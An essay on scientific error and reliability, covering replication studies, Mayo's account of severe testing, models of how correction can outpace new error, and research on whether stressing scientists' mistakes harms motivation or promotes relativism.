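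Their argument would be much weaker if scientists built on false findings as readily as on true ones. The evidence on this is mixed. In SCORE, people who read a claim and predicted whether it would replicate were right 76 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the method, so researchers seem able to tell them apart. If half of all findings are true and researchers pick out the true ones with that accuracy, about 77 per cent of the findings they select will be true, and one successful, well-powered replication would raise this to 98 per cent. But researchers may not use this ability when they write papers. The economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported in 2021 that studies that failed to replicate were cited more than studies that replicated. Only 12 per cent of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure.

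A field that tightened its standards and made discoveries faster would also count against them, and that is roughly what happened in the genetics of schizophrenia. However, geneticists became stricter only about what they claimed, and they began searching the whole genome instead of testing a few favourite genes. That wider search fits the view that science needs broad exploration. The case undermines only the idea that researchers must publish weak results to explore.

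### Mayo on severe tests

Shiffrin and colleagues describe how bad results disappear, while the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2004) tries to explain what scientists learn when a result survives. In her account, we have good evidence that an error is absent if a test did not detect it but very probably would have if it were present. A hypothesis passes a *severe* test when it agrees with the results and would very probably have failed if it were false.

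Hubble's distance to the Andromeda galaxy failed a severe test when Baade could not find the variable stars that his telescope should have shown at that distance. Laplace's search for atmospheric tides, which Shiffrin and colleagues describe, was not a severe test. In the 1820s he analysed decades of pressure readings from Paris and found no tide. The tide is real but barely perceptible in Paris, so he would probably have found nothing whether or not it existed.

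Severity also explains what is wrong with data dredging. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 0.05 level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one positive result even if there is nothing to find. Reporting only that result makes a claim look tested when it had little chance of failing. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, connects the replication failures in social and biological science with the minimal requirement of severity. Popper had asked scientists to try sincerely to refute their theories, but Laplace was sincere, and sincerity is not enough if the test could not have detected an error.

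Mayo distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones, and a claim can be one without being the other. Suppose a geneticist picks one variant at random from Ioannidis's 100,000 and gets a positive result at the 0.05 level. The claim that this variant matters has passed a test it would have failed 95 per cent of the time if it were false, yet it is still almost certainly false, because so few variants matter. Mayo could reply that this test is only a start and that the claim should face harder ones. A Bayesian would also recommend harder tests, but would add that a geneticist who stops after the first has no reason to believe the claim.

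Mayo's account is most useful for deciding which parts of a theory to trust. In *Learning from Error*, Mayo (2010) tries to explain why experimental effects remain stable when theories change, and to separate the parts of a theory that tests have supported from those they have not. Realists have had difficulty doing this in advance, but a physicist in 1850 could in principle have done it for light. Nineteenth-century interference experiments would very probably have gone differently if light did not behave like a wave, but they would have gone the same way without an ether, so they did not test the ether severely.

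In practice this would have been hard, because physicists took for granted that a wave needs a medium. To judge how severe a test is, scientists must work out what would have happened if the hypothesis were false, and they can do so only for the alternatives they have thought of. So Stanford's unconceived alternatives are a problem for Mayo too. She has a better answer for narrower claims, for example that a magnet bends cathode rays, which physicists can check in many ways without a complete theory of the electron.

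### When correction outpaces new error

The high rate of false findings is easier to reconcile with the reliability of much established science if we distinguish new claims from all the claims scientists accept. Suppose researchers in a field accept 50 true claims and 50 false ones every year. Each year they discard 10 per cent of the false claims they hold and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the true ones. The number of false claims levels off at 500, because researchers then discard 50 a year and add 50. The number of true claims levels off at 5,000. Once both numbers have levelled off, only about 9 per cent of accepted claims are false, although half of the new ones are.

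In general, if researchers add *a* false claims a year and discard a fraction *c* of the *F* false claims they already hold, the number of false claims falls whenever

*cF* > *a*

Discarding claims makes a field more reliable only if researchers discard false claims at a higher rate than true ones. If half of the accepted claims were false and researchers discarded both kinds at the same rate, half of the remaining claims would still be false, however many they discarded.

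If the number of new claims doubles every 20 years, as Fahrbach's figures for journal articles suggest, a larger share of accepted claims is recent and has had little checking. In the example, the share of false claims then settles at about 25 per cent instead of 9.

The models and the replication projects suggest what researchers need to do for correction to win:

- They retest the claims that others rely on, in studies with enough power and with an analysis they have chosen in advance.
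- They publish enough of the failures. In Nissen's model, 9 per cent of negative results may be enough if the statistics are honest, but over half may be needed if they are not.
- They make some of their checks with different methods and assumptions, and some of them explore theories far from the consensus.
- They stop relying on claims that fail.

Few fields meet all of these conditions, and some make checking very difficult. In SCORE, the data were available for only 24 per cent of a sample of 600 papers. But journals can change this quickly. In the economics and political science journals that Brodeur et al. studied, the share of papers that came with files for repeating the analysis rose from 59 per cent in 2014 to close to 90 per cent by 2021. At journals that appointed an editor to check the files, much of the improvement came within a year.

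## Whether stressing error discourages people or makes them relativists

Geneticists made their field more reliable partly by admitting to one another how often they had been wrong. Critics of error-centred accounts of science worry that people who hear such talk will work less hard. They also worry that, even if fallibilism doesn't imply relativism, people who hear a lot about scientists' mistakes may come to think that one opinion is as good as another.

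Nobody seems to have directly tested whether stressing error discourages people or makes them relativists. Researchers have instead studied pupils who read about struggling scientists, scientists who narrowly missed a grant, students whose experiments failed, and members of the public who saw a margin of error.

### Stories about struggling scientists

In *Even Einstein Struggled*, Lin-Siegler, Ahn and colleagues (2016) gave stories about Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and Michael Faraday to 402 pupils, aged about 16, in four New York high schools. Most of the pupils came from low-income families. The researchers randomly assigned pupils within each class to one of three versions. One described intellectual struggles, such as Faraday's failed attempts to build a machine that would turn electricity into motion. Another described personal struggles, such as poverty and prejudice, and the third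 described only achievements, as many textbooks do.

The researchers compared the pupils' science grades in the six weeks before the stories and the six weeks after. The table shows how many standard deviations each group's average was above the class average.

| Stories about | Pupils | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual struggles | 131 | 0.04 | 0.12 | +0.08 |
| Personal struggles | 136 | 0.13 | 0.17 | +0.04 |
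| Achievements | 135 | 0.22 | 0.08 | −0.14 |

After adjusting for earlier grades, both struggle groups did better than the achievement group. The effect was small: the type of story accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in later grades that earlier grades didn't explain. The gap arose mostly because the achievement group's grades fell, and neither struggle group improved significantly on its own earlier grades. Since every pupil read stories, we can't tell whether the struggle stories helped or the achievement stories did harm. Pupils with low grades did better after struggle stories than after achievement stories, while those with high grades did equally well with either.

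The type of story made no detectable difference, however, to pupils' answers about motivation. Before and after the stories, they were asked whether intelligence can grow, whether effort pays off, whether they liked challenging work, and how they would explain and respond to failing a test. Lin-Siegler and colleagues suggest that behaviour may change more easily than belief, or that general questions about intelligence may have missed a change in attitudes to science. Pupils did feel connected to more of the three scientists after reading about intellectual struggles (1.9 on average) than after reading about achievements (1.4).

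These results count mildly against the motivation objection, because pupils who read about famous scientists' mistakes became no less motivated and got slightly better grades than those who didn't. But the scientist overcomes the difficulty and succeeds in every story, so a pupil could finish all three convinced that hard work leads to the truth. According to the objection, people need this belief. To test fallibilism, pupils would also have had to read that Einstein's theory of gravity may be false too.

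Later experiments on struggle stories have had mixed results. Du, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Struggle Stories of Role Models Can Improve Students' Growth Mindsets*, gave 260 Chinese students five short stories about Chinese scientists in a single session. Undergraduates and graduate students who read about struggles were more inclined to think that intelligence can grow than those who read about achievements. High-school pupils, the group closest in age to the New Yorkers, showed no difference. In a second experiment, 80 undergraduates answered three questions about intelligence before the first story and after each one. Scores could range from 3 to 18, with higher scores meaning a stronger belief that intelligence is fixed. The average fell from 9.4 to 6.2 with struggle stories and rose from 9.9 to 11.2 with achievement stories.

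Those are large changes for less than half an hour's reading. But each struggle story ended with the message that scientists succeed through effort, and students who answer the same questions six times may work out what the experimenters hope to hear. Du and colleagues did not measure grades or how long students persisted at a task.

In 2020 the psychologist Danfei Hu and colleagues, including Lin-Siegler, gave people the same account of a scientist's struggles but told some that it was about Einstein and others that it was about Thomas Edison. They reported that those who were told it was about Edison were more motivated to work on a set of maths problems, apparently because people think of Edison as hard-working and of Einstein as a genius. So the effect of a story about error can depend on whether readers think the person in it is like them.

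### Grant applicants who narrowly missed

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied people who, unlike schoolchildren, had committed years to research. They compared junior scientists whose applications for a major US health research grant fell just below the funding threshold with those whose applications fell just above it. The two groups were very similar at the time of the decision, so later differences were probably due to the decision.

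A near miss raised an applicant's chance of disappearing permanently from the funding agency's records by more than 10 percentage points. Yet those who stayed did better than the narrow winners. In the first five years, about 16 per cent of their papers were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field, compared with about 13 per cent of the winners' papers.

The near-miss group may have done better only because its weaker applicants gave up. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by discarding the least-cited winners until the same share of each group remained. The near-miss group still did better, and they concluded that the setback itself had probably improved people's work.

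Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. They too found that, among applicants near the threshold who later applied again, those who had been rejected received more citations in the meantime. But they doubt that rejection caused this and explain why discarding the least-cited winners may not solve the problem.

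As a simplified example, suppose 100 people narrowly win a grant and 100 narrowly miss it, 20 people in each group do highly cited work, and the grant makes no difference to anyone's work. Forty winners apply again, regardless of how well their work is going, so 8 of them are highly cited. Only 20 near misses apply again, and they are the 20 whose work is going best, so all of them are highly cited. Discarding the 20 least-cited winners from those who applied again leaves 20 people in each group, but still only 8 highly cited winners. Rejection then appears to have improved people's work, when it only affected who applied again.

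Traag and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing everyone near the threshold, whether or not they applied again, and the difference in citations disappeared. When they looked at people who reapplied after ten years instead of five, they also found no advantage for the near misses at any funder. In the reviews that eLife published with *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, one referee thought that even the five-year result came from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. Another pointed out that winners may have to start a new line of research, which could delay their citations.

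The part of the original result about discouragement held up better. For a typical applicant, the chance of applying again within five years was 36 per cent after an award and 29 per cent after a rejection. Some of those who didn't reapply may have gone to another funder or another country, so the gap doesn't directly measure how many gave up research.

This is weak evidence about the effects of fallibilism. A rejected applicant has learned that a committee preferred other proposals, and may remain certain that her theory is true. Rejection also takes away money and time, unlike the belief that science is fallible. The result would support the critics only if hearing that theories often fail affected people the way losing a grant does. Hearing this might have the opposite effect on some people, because those who expect setbacks may take a rejection less personally.

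### Failed experiments and morale

Doctoral students who can't get an expected result experience a kind of error much closer to the one that worries the critics. Lubega, Anderson and Nelson (2023), in *Experience of irreproducibility as a risk factor for poor mental health*, surveyed 80 biomedical students at an American university and interviewed 37 of them. Among those surveyed, 84 per cent had failed at least once to repeat a result of their own, and 58 per cent had failed to repeat a published one.

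The interviewees described 42 such episodes. The most common reaction was self-doubt (29 per cent), followed by frustration (26 per cent), equanimity (21 per cent), depression or loss of motivation (17 per cent) and anxiety (7 per cent). In about a quarter of the episodes, the student's distress interfered with sleep, eating, work or relationships. One student nearly left graduate school. Looking back, students judged that 31 per cent of the episodes had harmed them overall, 17 per cent had helped them, and the rest had no strong effect either way.

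This partly supports the critics, because encountering error plainly discouraged some people. But the students' explanations of what had gone wrong suggest that they were not discouraged by a belief that science is fallible. In the 22 episodes where the interviewers could trace how a student's explanation changed, 82 per cent of the students had at first blamed themselves. By the time of the interview almost none still did, and many had decided that the original result was wrong. Beginners were affected most, partly because they trusted the published literature more. The students who reacted calmly were not surprised when a result failed to repeat, and none reported disruption to their daily lives.

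Students might suffer less if they heard about error early in their training. The psychologist Marcus Munafò told Nature that as a student he failed to replicate a finding that looked simple, had a crisis of confidence, and then discovered that his experience was not unusual. In *Science students' perspectives on how to decrease the stigma of failure*, Nunes, Du and colleagues (2021) asked first-year biology students in Toronto how to reduce that stigma. The students' most common suggestion was to talk more openly about failure.

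Neither study shows that this would work. The calm students in Wisconsin may have been calm for other reasons. Some already had successful projects and so had less to lose. The interviews also covered a small group at one university, all with secure funding, who were sometimes recalling events from years earlier.

Surveys of established researchers cover many more people, but their questions are less relevant. In 2016, 52 per cent of the 1,576 researchers who answered a Nature questionnaire said there was a significant reproducibility crisis, yet most still trusted the published literature. Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, put similar questions to 1,630 people who had recently published in biomedical journals. Seventy-two per cent saw a crisis, but only 27 per cent called it significant, compared with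 60 per cent of the medical researchers in the earlier survey. The two surveys recruited people differently, and only 7 per cent of the people Cobey and colleagues contacted gave usable answers, so the drop may not be real.

Only 5 per cent of the biomedical researchers thought that more than 80 per cent of the work in their field was reproducible, yet the researchers kept publishing. For *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2025) surveyed 452 professors in India and the United States. Most knew about the reproducibility crisis, and more than half had tried to repeat somebody else's work. Of those who had tried, only a third of the Americans and 15 per cent of the Indians reported clear success.

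These people show that researchers can keep working while doubting much of what their colleagues publish, but the samples probably missed anyone whom such doubts had driven out of research. The questions were also about the literature, not morale, and a researcher can distrust a field while being confident in her own work. In *Researchers on research integrity*, a survey of about 47,500 people in Europe and the United States, 59 per cent were very confident that their own research met high standards of integrity, and only 3 per cent were not very confident. Early-career researchers were less confident than those in later careers, with 64 per cent against 82 per cent very confident in the United States, and 43 per cent against 62 per cent in Europe. This may be because they have had less practice, or because the less confident ones leave research.

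### From certainty to "all opinions are equal"

The research most relevant to the objection about relativism concerns *epistemic beliefs*, people's beliefs about what knowledge is and how claims are justified. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist William Perry interviewed Harvard students throughout their degrees. Many arrived thinking that every question had a right answer and that the authorities knew it. When they noticed that the authorities disagreed, some concluded that everyone had a right to their own opinion and that no opinion was better than another. Some later compared opinions by the reasons behind them.

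Deanna Kuhn, another American psychologist, calls people at these three stages absolutists, multiplists and evaluativists. In this research, an "absolutist" is someone who expects answers to be certain, not a philosophical opponent of relativism. Multiplists accept something close to equal validity, which most philosophical relativists reject, so a student who becomes a multiplist has not come to agree with Kusch. But critics who say that talk of error makes people relativists probably have multiplism in mind.

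These stages suggest a plausible way that stressing error could make people relativists, as the critics fear. A student who believes that scientific facts are certain learns that scientists once believed in caloric and the ether, stops expecting certainty, and has no other way to tell a good theory from a bad one. Many people seem to stay near the middle stage for a long time. On a seven-stage scale developed by Patricia King and Karen Kitchener, American students in their final year of college averaged about stage 4. People at that stage accept that knowledge is uncertain but tend to justify their views in idiosyncratic ways. Advanced doctoral students averaged above stage 5, where people judge claims by the evidence within a particular context.

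However, people can be multiplists about some questions and not others. In a study published in 2000, Deanna Kuhn and colleagues asked children and adults about pairs of people who disagreed. Some pairs disagreed about which of two pieces of music was better, and others about which book's account of atoms was correct. The researchers asked whether only one person could be right and, if not, whether one view could be better than the other. People tended to give up certainty about tastes first and about the physical world last, but they tended to start weighing one view against another in the opposite order, beginning with questions of fact. So people who lose their certainty about atoms may think only briefly that every account of atoms is equally good, although they may always think so about music.

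Absolutism hardly prepares people better than multiplism does for following a scientific dispute, because an absolutist who discovers that two experts disagree has to conclude that one of them is ignorant or dishonest.

Several researchers have tried to help students weigh evidence without leaving them stuck at the middle stage. In Germany, Tom Rosman and colleagues gave psychology students findings that seemed to conflict, some suggesting that schools disadvantage girls and others that they disadvantage boys. The students had to work out the conditions under which each finding might hold. Questionnaires completed the same day showed that students tended to move towards evaluativism. The exercise shows students that experts disagree and lets them practise resolving the disagreement. But the students knew that the conflict could be resolved, which is not true of every scientific dispute, and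 same-day questionnaires cannot show whether the change will last.

In 2002 Rola Khishfe and Fouad Abd-El-Khalick reported on 62 Lebanese sixth-graders who did the same scientific investigations for about ten weeks. Half of them also discussed what the investigations showed about science, including that scientists' conclusions are tentative. Only that half changed their views substantially. This suggests that pupils don't pick up fallibilism just by doing experiments, but we can't tell from it whether any of them came to think that all conclusions were equally good.

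In 2000, Carol Smith and colleagues compared two American sixth-grade classes. In one, the same teacher had for several years asked pupils to state, test and revise their own ideas. These pupils were more likely than those in a conventionally taught class to describe science as developing ideas and testing them against evidence. Years of correcting their mistakes had apparently not made them relativists. But the study involved one exceptional teacher, and the pupils were not randomly assigned to the classes.

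In 2013, Krista Muis and Melissa Duffy reported on the beliefs and motivation of 63 graduate students taking a statistics course. In one section, the instructor encouraged students to question methods, compare approaches and justify their choices, instead of presenting statistics as a set of correct procedures. Over the term, these students came to see knowledge more as something people construct and justify. They also became more confident in their own ability and got better grades than students in the other section. These results are evidence against both objections, but they come from a small group learning one subject.

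These studies suggest that the way a teacher presents an error matters. Suppose one teacher says that Hubble was wrong about the distances to galaxies and that today's astronomers may be wrong too. A second teacher says the same but also explains how Baade discovered the mistake. Both have stressed error, but only the second has given the class a reason to prefer one estimate to the other. Nobody has compared these two lessons in an experiment, so it is only a reasonable guess that the first produces more multiplists.

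### Stated uncertainty and public trust

If people decided that scientific claims were no better than anyone else's, we would expect them to trust scientists less. Many experiments have tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In the best-known series, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues showed 5,780 people facts and figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, some with a statement of uncertainty. One of the five experiments took place on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range made people see that the figure was uncertain but reduced their trust only slightly. Saying only that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more.

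In an earlier experiment, from 2008, Jakob Jensen found that readers of news stories about cancer research trusted the scientists more when the scientists themselves mentioned the limitations of their work. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed dozens of experiments in 2020 and concluded that the effect depends on the type of uncertainty. Margins of error mostly did no harm, and sometimes increased trust or belief. Reports that experts disagreed had negative effects more often.

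News of failed replications is more damaging. In 2018 Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens reported that people who read about failed replications in psychology trusted the field's past research less, and that telling them about reforms did not make them trust its future research more. Tobias Wingen and colleagues found similar results in 2020. They tried to restore trust by describing psychologists' new openness, explaining why findings fail to replicate, and reporting that replication rates had recovered. None of these clearly worked, although their samples could have been too small to detect small effects.

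A failed replication can also harm the reputation of the scientist who reported the original finding. In experiments reported in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, people read about a successful or a failed attempt to replicate a scientist's work, then rated the scientist's competence, likability and integrity. They thought considerably less of the scientist after a failure. But Charles Ebersole and colleagues reported in 2016 that people's opinion of a scientist depended more on how the scientist responded to a failed replication than on whether the finding had replicated. People thought well of scientists who admitted they might have been wrong or who investigated further.

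Lower trust is weak evidence of relativism. A person who trusts psychology less after learning that about half of its findings fail to replicate is judging it by a standard, whereas a true multiplist would have no reason to think less of a finding because it had failed a test. That judgment may also be correct, since someone who had assumed that 95 per cent of findings replicate ought to become less trusting. To detect relativism, experimenters would have to ask whether people still think a well-tested finding deserves more belief than a badly tested one, but in these experiments they mostly asked only how much people trusted the research or the researcher.

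Overconfidence can also reduce trust. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues asked 328 British adults to read an announcement that presented the effectiveness of a new Covid-19 vaccine as either certain or uncertain. When participants then read new evidence that conflicted with the announcement, those who had read the confident version lost more trust in the vaccine. If scientists often have to correct themselves, admitting uncertainty may therefore have a better effect in the long term than its immediate effect suggests. However, the study took place in a single session and used an imaginary vaccine, whereas real corrections arrive over months.

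### The missing experiment

A proper test of the critics' predictions would require randomly assigning new researchers to hear different accounts of science and following them for several years. Doctoral students would be good subjects because they are choosing projects and deciding whether to stay in research. One group would take a course that presents science as a growing body of established results. Another would learn, through cases like phlogiston and the replication projects, that error is common and will always be part of science. A third would study the same errors but also learn how scientists discovered each one and why the replacement was better. The third group is needed to tell whether any harm to the second came from hearing about error at all or from hearing about it without an account of progress.

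To measure motivation, the experimenters could record how long students persisted with difficult problems and how many left research. A student who drops a hopeless project early may be making better use of what she has learned than one who spends another two years on it, so they should also check how well the students' findings later replicated and how quickly the students caught their own mistakes. To test for relativism, they could show students two rival theories with unequal evidence and ask whether one was better supported, and whether that judgement could hold for people with different standards. The second question would distinguish multiplists from relativists of Kusch's kind, who might agree that one theory was better supported but deny that any neutral standard made it so.

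The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 10 per cent of students normally leave within three years, and the experimenters want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 15 per cent. By the usual formula, at a significance threshold of 0.05, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680 students.

Students in the same department talk to one another, so it would be safer to assign whole departments. If each department had 20 students and their outcomes were only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), each group would need about 1,330 students, or 67 departments. Students would also hear about failed replications from their supervisors and the news, whichever course they took. This would make the groups more alike and any effect harder to find.

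A department could run a cheaper version in its existing introductory course by randomly assigning students to one of two sets of historical cases and recording how they respond the first time an experiment fails. This would take a year or two and miss effects on careers, but it would at least test how a belief about science affects people who do it.
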